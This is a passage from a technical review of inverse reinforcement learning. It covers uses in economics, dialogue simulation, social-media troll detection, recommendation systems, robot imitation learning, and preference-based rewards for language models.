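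Cao and colleagues proved that an agent's behavior in two different environments can reveal its reward, which supports this approach. But the proof assumes that the agent knows how each environment works. An animal in a new maze has to learn this first, and its goals may change while it learns.

The worm and mouse studies compared different conditions but fitted a new reward to each. A harder test would be to fit the reward, move the water port, and predict the mice's new routes without refitting.

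### What economists do differently

Economists have inferred preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, using a method called dynamic discrete choice. Like recursive logit in the study of route choice, it is mathematically nearly the same as maximum entropy IRL, but Rawat and Rust explain that economists interpret the equations differently. In economists' models, a person always picks the best option, and the choices look random because the person sees things that the researcher doesn't. In maximum entropy IRL, the choices really are random, and Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why anyone would value randomness for its own sake. The difference matters in the laboratory because if a mouse turns right in response to a smell, recording smells would make its behavior more predictable, but no measurement would help if the choice were truly random.

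Economists also deal with ambiguous rewards more explicitly. They often fix the reward of one action in every state, for example by assuming that doing nothing is worth zero. The other rewards can then be calculated from the choice probabilities, if the person's beliefs and discount factor are known. But if a mouse enjoys resting at home, setting the reward for staying still to zero everywhere will distort the estimates of its other rewards without making the fit any worse.

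Researchers usually assume that people's beliefs match the true odds. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods that learn directly from recorded changes of state make this assumption implicitly. When the reward is obvious, researchers can infer the beliefs instead. Anderson and colleagues (2025) assign professional tennis players a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The players' choices of where to serve are not the best available, which the researchers attribute to mistaken beliefs about how each serve affects the chance of winning. A biologist can make the reward almost as obvious by leaving an animal so thirsty that water is its only plausible goal.

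Economists have also carried out the harder test of predicting behavior under new conditions. Todd and Wolpin (2006) fitted a model to families in the control group of a field experiment on school subsidies in Mexico, then used it to predict how families offered the subsidy would behave. Rawat and Rust report that the predictions were accurate. The data used to fit the model included no families with a subsidy, so the model could not have succeeded just by reproducing the behavior in that data.

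## Modeling the users of software and social media

Websites and apps record what people do automatically, so researchers can apply IRL to millions of choices without giving people GPS loggers. They first have to turn the log into a decision problem. For a social media account, the state may be the feedback it has just received, and the actions may be to post, reply or stay silent. In a game, the state may be the player's position and score, and the actions may be the available moves. For someone phoning a restaurant-booking system, the state is what the system has understood so far, and the action is what the caller says next. The caller's reward might be a fixed amount for completing the booking, minus a penalty for each turn of the conversation.

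Some of these problems closely resemble ones in transport. *Learning Data-Driven Objectives to Optimize Interactive Systems* (2018) cites work by Ziebart, Dey and Bagnell that used IRL to predict what a person is pointing at on a screen from the first part of the movement, much as the taxi model inferred a cab's destination. Social media is harder to model because the next state depends on other users and on what the platform chooses to show.

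### Simulated callers for dialogue systems

A dialogue system that learns by trial and error needs many conversations, and recording real ones is expensive, so developers train it on simulated users. In *User simulation in dialogue systems using inverse reinforcement learning*, Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues (2011) observed that existing simulators were designed mainly to reproduce the statistics of recorded dialogues. They proposed giving the simulated user a reward inferred from those dialogues.

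IRL is attractive here because a simulated user with a goal can respond to a system that nobody has recorded people using. Suppose the old system asked for the type of food, the price and the area one at a time, and a new version asks for all three at once. A simulator that copies recorded answers has no example to follow. A simulator with a reward of 20 for the right restaurant and −1 per turn can calculate that three separate answers would earn 17 and one combined answer 19, so it gives the combined answer. Real callers also adapt to a new system, and *Inverse reinforcement learning for interactive systems* (Pietquin, 2013) applied IRL to the mutual adaptation of users and systems, as well as to simulating and grouping users.

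The best test of a simulated user is whether a system trained on it works well with real people. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation* (2018) applied this test to a neural network simulator that learned directly from restaurant dialogues, without inferring a reward. Systems trained with this simulator did better with real users than systems trained with a popular rule-based one. The result shows that a simulator can be useful without an inferred reward, though not whether direct learning works better than IRL.

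### YouTube comments and limited attention

Most IRL studies assume that some reward explains the behavior. Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, tested that assumption on 140,000 videos from 2007 to 2015. They treated all viewers of a video category, such as gaming or news, as one decision maker. The state is whether a video had more than 10,000 views after one day. The action is the group's response after two days, classified by whether there were many or few comments and whether the balance of likes and dislikes was negative, neutral or positive.

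Viewers in the model judge a video's popularity imperfectly, and judging it better costs attention. A reward explains their behavior if it meets two conditions:

- Viewers could not have gained by replacing one kind of response with another wherever they used it.
- They could not have gained by swapping the attention they paid to different categories.

For example, if viewers distinguish popular videos from unpopular ones more accurately in sports than in education, popularity should matter more to their reward in sports. Otherwise, they could have done better by paying closer attention to education videos instead.

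Ten of the 18 categories, which contain 90% of the videos, met both conditions, and the rest failed narrowly. All 18 passed when the researchers dropped the attention condition and applied only the first.

Hoiles and colleagues also report predicting commenting behavior with 83% accuracy. This figure comes from 18 cases, one for popular and one for unpopular videos in each of nine categories. The inferred rewards correctly predicted whether there would be many or few comments in 15 cases, but predicted the exact response in only five. A rule that popular videos get many comments and unpopular videos get few would have been right in 16.

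The explanation is also doubtful. The researchers conclude that users prefer to comment on popular videos, but they also found that the number of comments is roughly 0.023 × views^0.88. By that formula, a video with 10,000 views gets about 76 comments and one with 100,000 gets about 578, so comments per view fall from 0.76% to 0.58%. Popular videos get more comments because more people watch them, even though each view is slightly less likely to lead to a comment.

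### Inferring what troll accounts want

Before the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had people run Twitter accounts that spread propaganda. *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara, 2020) inferred a separate reward function for each of 342 of these troll accounts and 1,981 ordinary ones. An account's state depends on whether other accounts have just retweeted it, replied to or mentioned it, or done nothing. The account then tweets, retweets, replies or stays silent. Each of the 12 combinations of state and action has its own reward, and a standard classifier uses these 12 rewards to predict whether the account is a troll.

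The classifier scored a randomly chosen troll higher than a randomly chosen user 89.1% of the time (the area under the curve). It caught 79.5% of the trolls and correctly cleared 83.2% of the users. Luceri and colleagues call this conservative, but too many of the classifier's flags would be false alarms for a platform to act on them automatically. About one account in 1,000 was a troll in the tweets they started from, and at that rate the classifier would flag about 210 ordinary accounts for every troll it caught.

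Luceri and colleagues also wanted the rewards to explain the trolls' behavior. On average, trolls had a higher reward for tweeting regardless of the feedback they received, while ordinary users had a higher reward for being retweeted. The researchers conclude that trolls concentrate on spreading content however others respond.

The published reward formula supports little of that conclusion. It adds a weight for the feedback to a weight for the action, so the extra reward for tweeting over staying silent is the same in every state. Such a model can't show whether feedback changes an account's desire to tweet. It is also odd that accounts whose job is to spread a message would care less about retweets. They may post on a schedule, which the model can't represent because its state doesn't include the time.

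### Detecting trolls without a reward

Luceri and colleagues turned to IRL after another method failed to separate trolls from other accounts. That method grouped accounts by their sequences of actions, but four of its five groups contained between 14% and 17% trolls, close to the overall share of 15%. Because the method ignored feedback from other accounts and did not learn from labeled examples of trolls, its failure is weak evidence that detecting trolls requires inferring a reward.

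Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues (2022), a group that included Luceri and Ferrara, made a fairer comparison in *Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs*. They trained a neural network directly on sequences of feedback and actions. The network labels each stretch of 200 steps as typical of a troll or a user, and an account's score is the share of its stretches labeled as a troll's. Including feedback raised the area under the curve for individual stretches from about 82% to 99%, so feedback was very useful even to a model that doesn't infer a reward.

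The group ran its whole-account tests on the 2016 data and on accounts that discussed the 2020 US election and came from state-linked campaigns, mostly tied to Iran, Cuba and Uganda. The last row of the table gives the better of two methods that analyze tweet text.

| Method | Accuracy, 2016 | Area under the curve, 2016 | Accuracy, 2020 | Area under the curve, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards inferred by IRL | 83.0% | 89.1% | 75.6% | 81.8% |
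| Direct sequence classifier | 90.6% | 90.5% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Text | 98.9% | 99.8% | 93.4% | 98.3% |

The direct classifier was more accurate than IRL on both sets, though IRL ranked the 2020 accounts slightly better. Using text worked much better than either method.

*Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) made a similar comparison on Reddit, using 99 accounts linked to the same Russian agency. Each of the 25 runs matched them with 99 similarly active ordinary accounts. The model has 12 states, such as having just received a reply that disagrees, and six actions, such as starting a thread or waiting. The simplest method counts how often an account takes each action in each state. The IRL method infers a reward for each state, calculates the action probabilities that this reward implies, and gives only those probabilities to the classifier.

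The table shows the macro-F1 score, which balances missed accounts against false alarms and gives trolls and ordinary users equal weight.

| Input to the classifier | Full history | First three steps only |
|---|---|---|
| Action frequencies | 93.9% | 91.4% |
| Action probabilities from IRL | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| Action probabilities from adversarial imitation | 94.9% | 88.9% |
| Text | 91.2% | 74.2% |

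With 198 accounts per run, one percentage point is about two accounts, so the three behavioral methods are practically tied on full histories. On short histories, simple counts did better than IRL. This result is more informative because assuming that people pursue a reward should help most when data are scarce, as in forecasting. Simple counts also scored higher than IRL, 93.4% to 89.9%, when the researchers replaced 10% of the actions with random ones.

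IRL calculates an account's reward from the same record that the other classifiers use, so the reward can only rearrange that information into a more useful form, and in these tests it rarely did. The counts were also easier to interpret. For example, half of the Reddit trolls belonged to a group in which starting threads made up a median of 84.6% of actions, and trolls in general seldom replied to anyone.

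Both groups argue that behavior will be harder to fake than text now that language models can write convincing posts. The evidence is limited, since the trolls in both studies were active before such models were common. Schneider and colleagues also simulated trolls taking over ordinary accounts. When half of an account's history was genuine, counting actions did no better than analyzing text. Three of the 99 trolls consistently escaped detection because they mostly replied to others, and an operator could presumably tell an AI agent to do the same.

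### Everyday routines

A person trying to break a bad habit needs to know what triggers it, and a prediction of their next action doesn't provide that. *Modeling and Understanding Human Routine Behavior* (2016) describes routines as actions people perform in the situations that trigger them, from the order of a family's day to how someone drives through an intersection. It argues that earlier models left out the causal link between situation and action, and it recovers this link from byproducts of an existing algorithm for predicting activity.

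The reward is mainly a means of getting a more useful result, a list of situations and the actions that tend to follow them. Suppose a driver rolls through a stop sign on 60% of the mornings when they are late and 10% of other mornings. Being late seems to be the trigger, but the road may also be emptier at that hour, which would make stopping seem less necessary. Fitting a model to recorded driving can identify possible triggers, but confirming one requires a test, such as having the driver leave earlier and seeing whether the habit disappears.

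Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning*, model sequences of daily activities and trips together, since people mostly travel to do something. *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how similarly Reddit users behave and compares this with how similar their topics are. Like the troll study on Reddit, it calculates its measure from the action probabilities that IRL produces, so the reward is an intermediate step.

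### Why recommendation systems predict clicks

Most widely used recommendation systems predict a click, a rating or the next item a user will choose. Predicting a single choice can be the same calculation as IRL. Suppose a page shows three videos, and users pick them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Under the maximum entropy rule, the first video's reward is 0.69 higher than the second's, because users pick it twice as often and exp(0.69) is about 2. The second's reward is 1.10 higher than the third's. A click predictor that uses the same exponential formula would learn the same differences between the videos' scores.

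IRL gives a different answer from a click predictor only when people make a choice now because of what it leads to later, as a driver does when taking a slow street to reach a highway. Someone browsing videos can seldom plan like this, because the system decides what to show next. Modeling the planning would also take a lot of computation. If the state were the last five videos watched from a catalog of 10,000, there would be 10²⁰ possible states. A click predictor can take the same history as input and score each candidate video without solving a planning problem.

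A company also usually knows what it wants from the system, such as purchases or subscriptions. It can measure these directly and test each change on a random sample of users, so it doesn't have to infer its objective from their behavior.

The case for IRL is that rewards chosen by hand may not reflect what users want. *Learning Data-Driven Objectives to Optimize Interactive Systems* notes that developers typically choose the reward this way, using measures such as clicks, and proposes inferring it from users' interactions instead. Clicks can mislead because someone who finds the answer in the first search result clicks once, while someone who can't find it may click ten times. A system that maximizes clicks would therefore favor the worse results. An inferred reward could avoid this mistake if the data showed that satisfied users stop early.

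IRL assumes that people act roughly in their own interest. If someone scrolls for two hours every night and regrets it, IRL will infer that the person values scrolling, and a system that optimized the inferred reward would encourage more of it. Usage logs don't record the regret, so the developer would have to ask users what they prefer, as developers of language models do when they have people compare answers.

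## Why direct imitation displaced reward inference in many applications

Methods that don't infer a reward predicted doctors' scan orders and spotted troll accounts better than IRL did, and they now dominate traffic forecasting. They also displaced IRL in robot manipulation, where the reasons are clearest because some of the researchers who brought IRL to robot arms later helped build the large models that copy demonstrations.

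### The practical costs of IRL

The largest drawback of reward inference is the computation it requires. The algorithm must plan again after every change to the reward, which is manageable on a road map, where route searches are fast. A robot arm handling objects usually has no such planner and must find good behavior by trial and error. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, object that this turns the fairly easy problem of imitating an expert into repeatedly solving a harder one. They prove that the number of trials can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If a robot makes 30 choices between two actions and only one sequence earns the reward, it may have to try about a billion sequences before the algorithm can update the reward and repeat the search. Cloning fits a model to the recorded actions once and needs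 no trials.

IRL also needs a way to find out what would happen if the robot acted differently. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) note in *Guided Cost Learning* that most early IRL algorithms assumed perfect knowledge of how actions change the state, which engineers rarely have for a robot that handles objects. They can build a simulator, which may get friction wrong, or let the real robot practice. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) write in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* that IRL methods can require thousands of practice attempts. At 30 seconds each, 5,000 attempts would take about 42 hours, and someone would have to put the objects back after each attempt.

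IRL training can be unstable because the reward and the policy keep changing in response to each other. A policy trained on one reward may do badly under the next. In simulations by Han and colleagues, the success rates of some IRL methods rose and then fell. Behavioral cloning reduces a single measure of error on fixed data, so it is easier to tell whether training is working.

Many users also don't need the reward. A company that wants a robot to load plates into a rack only needs the movement. Swamy and colleagues observe that economists and cognitive scientists often analyze the reward itself, while machine-learning researchers more commonly use IRL to imitate or forecast behavior.

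### How small errors compound

The classic objection to cloning is that it learns only from situations the expert reached. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Suppose a cloned policy picks a wrong action at an average rate of e in the expert's situations, the task lasts T steps, and each step costs at most 1. The policy's total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

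e × T²

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the limit is 100, which means failure at every step.

For example, a robot on a narrow ledge might fall at its first wrong action and fail at every step after that. If its error rate averages 0.01 over 100 steps and the errors are spread evenly, it has a 63% chance of falling within those steps and fails for 37 of them on average. But the same average could also mean that the robot always errs at the first step and never again, in which case it fails for all 100.

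If the robot also trains on the situations its own mistakes lead to, the limit becomes

u × e × T

Here e is the error rate in the robot's own situations, and u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over right afterward. When the expert can fix any mistake immediately, u is 1 and the limit is 1 × 0.01 × 100 = 1, compared with 100 for plain cloning. On the ledge, nobody can undo a fall, so u can be as high as 100 and the corrections don't help. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, questioning the expert brings no improvement over cloning. The objection to cloning is therefore strongest when mistakes are easy to fix but the recordings don't show anyone fixing them.

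### Corrections, blocks of actions and more data

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to supply those examples. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the policy and return to step 2.

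DAgger needs neither a reward nor a planner. It outperformed earlier imitation methods at steering in a kart-racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

It is hard for a person to give the correct action for every situation. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning from Interventions* that a driver who gives steering advice without controlling the car tends to respond late and then overcorrect. In their method, the expert watches, takes over only when necessary, and then hands back control. The learner copies the recoveries and treats any stretch without an intervention as good enough. In simulated and real driving tests, it learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control, although the expert had to watch for longer. The method reintroduces a small element of IRL because the learner infers how good each action is from when the expert steps in.

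Engineers can also create examples of corrections through data augmentation. For instance, software can shift a recorded camera image sideways, as if the car had drifted, and pair it with the steering that would bring the car back. Engineers can instead disturb the expert's controls slightly during the demonstrations, so that the recordings show the expert recovering.

Predicting several actions at once gives a robot fewer chances to make a mistake. If it predicts ten at a time, it makes only 10 predictions in a 100-step task. If 1% of those predictions are wrong, the limit on failures is 0.01 × 10² = 1 block of ten steps, or 10 failed steps instead of 100. The real gain is probably smaller, because a longer prediction is harder to get right and the robot can't react until the block ends. In 2023, Tony Zhao and co-workers used this technique, called action chunking, to train two low-cost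 robot arms to do tasks such as slotting a battery into place. They reported success rates of 80–90% from about ten minutes of demonstrations.

More data lowers the error rate e, and cutting e from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts the limit from 100 to 10. Cloning also often does far better than this limit. Swamy and colleagues note that simple cloning matches the expert on standard simulated control tasks when given 25 demonstrations. They had to replace some of the robot's actions with random ones to make the tasks hard enough for a useful comparison with IRL.

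### Keeping the policy and discarding the cost

Finn and colleagues designed guided cost learning to make IRL practical on a real robot arm without a model of the dynamics or hand-designed features. Maximum entropy IRL needs Z, a sum with one term for every possible motion, which is too long to compute. The algorithm estimates Z from motions the robot has tried, and divides each motion's term by the probability of trying it so that common motions don't count too heavily. Random motions would be nearly useless because almost none of them would complete a task such as putting a plate in a rack. The robot therefore improves its policy a little under the current cost, tries new motions, and uses them to update the cost, so it never has to solve the whole planning problem between updates.

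The researchers tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, using 25 to 30 demonstrations per task in which a person guided the arm by hand. One task was to place a plate gently in a dish rack, and the other was to pour almonds into a cup that the robot could locate only with its camera. The researchers had also tried writing a cost function by hand for the plate task, but the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

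The table shows the success rates. For the last column, the researchers held the learned cost fixed and used it to train a new policy for a different position of the rack or cup.

| Task | Earlier IRL method | Policy trained together with the cost | New policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The learned cost function for pouring transferred badly. The robot did well with a new cup position only if it kept adjusting the cost function while it practiced there. Finn and colleagues explain that for complex skills the learned costs describe the demonstrations only locally, and that a user can still get the behavior by "retaining the learned policy, and discarding the cost function." The poor transfer undercuts the usual argument for IRL, that a reward should transfer better than a policy. The real-robot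 tests did not include direct imitation, so they don't show how much of the success could have come from the demonstrations alone.

### Adversarial imitation

Also in 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning, the method that Bhattacharyya and colleagues later used for highway driving. Swamy and colleagues describe it as a game over the quantity

expert's total reward − policy's total reward

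One player chooses a reward function to maximize the gap between the expert's expected reward and the robot's, and the other chooses the robot's policy to minimize it. Suppose the expert slows down before touching a plate and the robot doesn't. The first player rewards slow approaches, the robot learns to slow down, and the first player looks for another difference. If the true reward is among those allowed, the robot does as well as the expert under it once no allowed reward scores the expert higher than the robot. Abbeel and Ng had made the same argument for matching a list of features.

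Adversarial imitation fell between IRL and cloning. It kept IRL's training loop but did not use the final reward, which becomes nearly flat when training succeeds, as in the study of eye movements. Users still had to let the policy practice and deal with unstable training. Cloning avoids both problems, so it is the obvious choice for someone who wants only the policy and has enough demonstrations to make cloning accurate.

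### Large models trained by imitation

Robotics laboratories have since collected far more demonstrations. Open X-Embodiment, a dataset pooled from many laboratories, has more than a million recorded trajectories from 22 kinds of robot. Imitation suits this data because a single objective, predicting the recorded actions, covers every task. With IRL, researchers would have to learn a reward that works for all the tasks and have the robots practice them.

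In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a model trained mainly by imitation that could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The model's developers include Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, two of the three researchers who developed guided cost learning.

In the essay *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder reports that robotics companies and laboratories are now trying to scale up imitation and then refine the results with methods built on DAgger. Vedder says they do this because they learned the value of scale from language models, which began by imitating huge amounts of text. Robotics has no equivalent of the internet to supply training data, so a lack of data still limits progress. Vedder also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first publicly released model of its kind trained on both first-person recordings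 of people and recordings of remote-controlled robots. It could control robots on basic tasks without further training.

The success rate of imitation depends heavily on the task and the amount of data. In tests by Han and colleagues, Diffusion Policy, a widely used imitation method, learned from ten demonstrations of each task. It succeeded 94% of the time at pushing a block but only 12% of the time at picking one up and placing it elsewhere.

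### Reducing the cost of practice

IRL's defenders have worked to reduce the computation it requires. Swamy and colleagues use the demonstrations to choose where the learner starts practicing. In the task with 30 choices, a learner that starts from the expert's position just before the last choice has only two options to compare. Once it has settled that choice, it can start one step earlier, and so on back to the first choice. It finishes the task after 60 comparisons instead of a billion.

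With this shortcut, the learner practices mainly in situations the expert reached, so its errors can again grow with T². Swamy and colleagues therefore mix the two kinds of practice, for example by starting half the attempts from the expert's states and half from the normal starting point. In simulation, this method outperformed both cloning and standard adversarial imitation on four of five tasks.

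They also give a small example of what a robot can learn from practice. A robot travels along three parallel lanes for 100 steps and should stay out of the bottom one. The expert always stays in the middle. The robot has a 10% chance of slipping down one lane at the second step and otherwise goes straight. A robot that copies the expert starts in the middle and spends an average of 9.9 steps in the bottom lane. A robot that practices can learn to move up at the first step, which the expert never did, so that a slip only takes it back to the middle.

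A simulator can start from any state, but *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such restarts impractical on real robots, which can't begin with objects already in midair. It describes a simpler alternative: add the expert's recordings to the learner's own experience and label them with high rewards. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and Wu (2024) also train on a mixture of expert data and the learner's own experience, so that the learner wastes less time on behavior very unlike the expert's. They write that IRL can need fewer demonstrations than behavioral cloning and resist compounding errors better, but that it requires repeated reinforcement learning.

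### IRL on real robots in 2026

Han and colleagues have provided some of the best recent evidence for IRL on real robots. Their system, MPAIL2, receives recordings of what the robot saw and how it was positioned during each demonstration, but not the commands that moved it. It learns three main things as it practices:

- a world model, which predicts how the robot's actions will change what it observes
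- a reward, which is high for the demonstrations and low for the robot's own experience
- a value function, which estimates the reward beyond the next few steps

Before each move, the robot uses the world model to predict the results of many short action sequences and favors those with the highest predicted total reward. The system therefore doesn't need a simulator or known dynamics. The researchers trained it from scratch three times on each task, with 10 demonstrations for each of the two block tasks and 15 for placing a mug on a plate.

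| Method | Pushing a block | Picking and placing | Mug on plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2, best saved version | 100% | 82% | 55% |
| MPAIL2, final version | 62% | 68% | 35% |
| Best version without the planner | 64% | 16% | 4% |
| Direct imitation (Diffusion Policy) | 94% | 12% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning with a supplied reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MPAIL2 learned to pick and place in under 40 minutes, including the time to reset the objects. Early on, after missing a grasp, it continued the demonstrated movement as if it were holding the block, much as the cloned policy did. After about ten minutes of practice, it had learned to try the grasp again. According to the compounding-error argument, a cloned policy will lack this kind of recovery.

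Comparing the final versions is fairer, because the researchers chose the best versions after seeing their test results. In the final versions, IRL was far better than imitation at picking and placing, about equal on the mug task, and clearly worse at pushing a block. The fall from 100% to 62% on the block task also shows that instability remains a problem.

The comparison gave imitation very few demonstrations. An operator had to reset the objects while MPAIL2 practiced, and could have spent that time recording more demonstrations. In a simulated pick-and-place task with 30 demonstrations, imitation succeeded 47% of the time and the final version of MPAIL2 50%. The comparison also left out large pretrained models, which might need only a few demonstrations of a new task.

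Han and colleagues tested transfer by having a robot that had learned to pick and place in one direction learn the opposite direction. The best version succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 53% for a robot that started from scratch. For the final versions, the figures were 47% and 43%, so the advantage had almost disappeared. The researchers think the robot mainly carried over what it had learned about objects and how they move, which would mean the gain came more from the world model than from the reward.

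### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Imitation alone may not make robots reliable enough. Vedder considers it "untenable for humans to DAgger the model for every new task" and expects robotics developers to add reinforcement learning after imitation, as language model developers now do. Vedder prefers to recreate real scenes in a simulator, train the policy there, and then run it on the real robot. Legged robots already learn in simulation from rewards that engineers write.

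Reinforcement learning needs a reward, so using it brings back the original problem of where to get one. Gammelli and colleagues describe an intermediate approach that keeps the training objective of imitation but copies only the highest-scoring demonstrations, or gives better actions more weight. This approach also needs a way to score the demonstrations or actions. A person can often judge whether a robot arm's attempt succeeded, but until the robot first succeeds, every reward is zero and it learns little.

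*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations to fill in the missing guidance. Other reward models trained on video can need a lot of data, in one case over 200 hours of demonstrations for tasks like folding T-shirts.

Their system, FLORA, learns from five demonstrations. Software tracks points on the gripper and the objects, a language model writes a short program that turns their positions into a progress score, and an optimizer adjusts the numbers in the program. The robot's reward at each step is

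success reward + γ × (progress after the step) − (progress before it)

where γ is the discount factor. This resembles the progress reward in drone racing. If γ is 1, a robot that lifts a lid and lets it fall back gains and then loses the same amount, and hovering near the goal earns nothing. A known theorem guarantees that adding progress in this way doesn't change which policy is best. But a robot that lifts an object and then drops it ends up with about the same total as one that never grasped it, so FLORA also records milestones to preserve some credit for partial success.

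Xu and colleagues used these rewards to train a real arm to insert a peg, open a box and unscrew a light bulb. The same rewards worked without retraining when the team changed the objects' positions, the camera angle or the objects themselves. FLORA infers less than classical IRL does, because it receives a separate signal for whether the task succeeded and learns only how to recognize progress toward that goal from the demonstrations.

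## Why comparisons replaced demonstrations as a source of rewards

In preference learning, researchers show people two attempts at a task, ask which is better, and fit a reward that explains the answers. As in drone acrobatics, the judges only have to recognize good behavior, so they can teach a simulated one-legged robot a backflip that none of them could demonstrate. Imitation aims to reproduce the demonstrator, but comparisons can keep improving a system after it surpasses its judges, because they can still choose the better of two attempts.

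### The choice rule with two options

Most preference learning uses the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r is the reward of each attempt. The judge picks A half the time if the rewards are equal, 73% of the time if A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. Chess ratings similarly use the gap in points between two players to predict how often one beats the other.

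The formula above is the maximum entropy rule from IRL with only two paths. That rule gives A a probability of exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), and dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) produces the formula. Preference learning is therefore closely related to IRL, but it uses different data and leaves some of the same ambiguity about the reward.

The main practical difference is that the normalizing constant Z has only two terms for a comparison, so a computer can fit the reward without a planner. A comparison provides at most one bit of information, while a driver who picks one of 1,000 equally likely routes reveals about ten bits. But a person may need only a few seconds to make a comparison.

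### A backflip from an hour of answers

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the method practical for large neural networks. Three processes run at the same time:

1. A policy practices in a simulator and tries to maximize the current reward.
2. A person compares pairs of clips of the policy's behavior, each one or two seconds long.
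3. A second network, which computes the reward, learns to predict the person's answers.

The model assumes that the person answers at random 10% of the time, so a few careless answers can't distort the reward too much.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the system nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, it matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning in some games but never got past the first level of Q*bert. People took three to five seconds per comparison, or between 30 minutes and five hours per task. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. The researchers made those comparisons themselves, and they had no obvious way to write a reward for a backflip.

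Christiano and colleagues showed that a modest number of comparisons can replace a hand-written reward in simulation. They did not test imitation on the same tasks, so their results don't show whether demonstrations would have done better where people could provide them.

### Summaries that people preferred to the originals

A study at OpenAI did compare the method with imitation. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started with a language model trained to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries and trained a reward model on them with the Bradley-Terry rule. Reinforcement learning then maximized

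reward − β × log(new model's probability of the summary / imitation model's probability)

The second term keeps the new model close to the imitation model, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike its training data. If the new model makes a summary ten times as likely as the imitation model did, the penalty is 2.3β. In theory, the best policy multiplies the imitation model's probability for each summary by exp(reward / β), then scales the results to add up to 1. The study of worms used the same form, with momentum in place of the imitation model.

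People preferred summaries from a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times as large. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters reached about 65%, even after adjusting for length. About a third of its lead over imitation came from writing longer summaries. It also summarized news articles almost as well as a model trained to imitate news summaries, although it had been trained to summarize only Reddit posts.

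The system therefore surpassed its demonstrators, but they were Reddit users who may not have taken much care. Preference learning also received far more paid human effort. The labelers worked for thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford a baseline in which people spent the same effort writing good summaries. Some of the gain could have come from better human data rather than from the use of comparisons.

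### Rewards in language model training today

Both studies are now history, though their method remains in use. Developers still use demonstrations in post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on huge amounts of text into a useful assistant. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers is behavioral cloning under another name. For the reinforcement learning that often follows, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three sources of reward:

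- human preferences
- automatic checks, such as comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution
- rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model applies to each answer

According to *PaperGym* (2026), automatic checks have become the dominant method for training models to reason. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that preference-based reward models apply to almost any task but need preference data and can be opaque, while checks are reliable but work only when a program can verify the answer. Like the rewards in drone racing, these checks need neither demonstrations nor comparisons.

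### Bringing IRL to language models

Writing text fits a Markov decision process well. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is the text with that token added. In their review, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out that only the reward is missing. IRL is easier to apply to text than to a robot because the effect of adding each token is known.

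Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared IRL with supervised fine-tuning at Google DeepMind. The group included Matt Barnes, who had led the Google Maps study. Their main method adds a penalty to the cloning loss:

loss = −log P(expert's token) + λ × (implied reward)²

implied reward = V(text so far) + log P(expert's token) − γ × V(text with that token added)

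V estimates the value of continuing from a given text, and γ is the discount factor. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary fine-tuning. A larger λ ties each token's probability more closely to the value of what follows, so the model learns from whole sequences as well as single tokens.

The gains in accuracy on math problems and summaries were small. On English-to-German translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose by up to 2.16 points from about 32. The outputs were also more varied. Because the method needs no newly generated text, an update for the smallest model took only slightly longer than with fine-tuning, at 196 milliseconds compared with 189. For the largest of the three models timed, an update took 1,355 milliseconds, compared with 1,031 for fine-tuning.

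Adversarial imitation was slower and much less stable. A language model can end its answer at any point, so it can learn to stop at once if its rewards are negative. When rewards were positive, models often kept writing until they reached the length limit.

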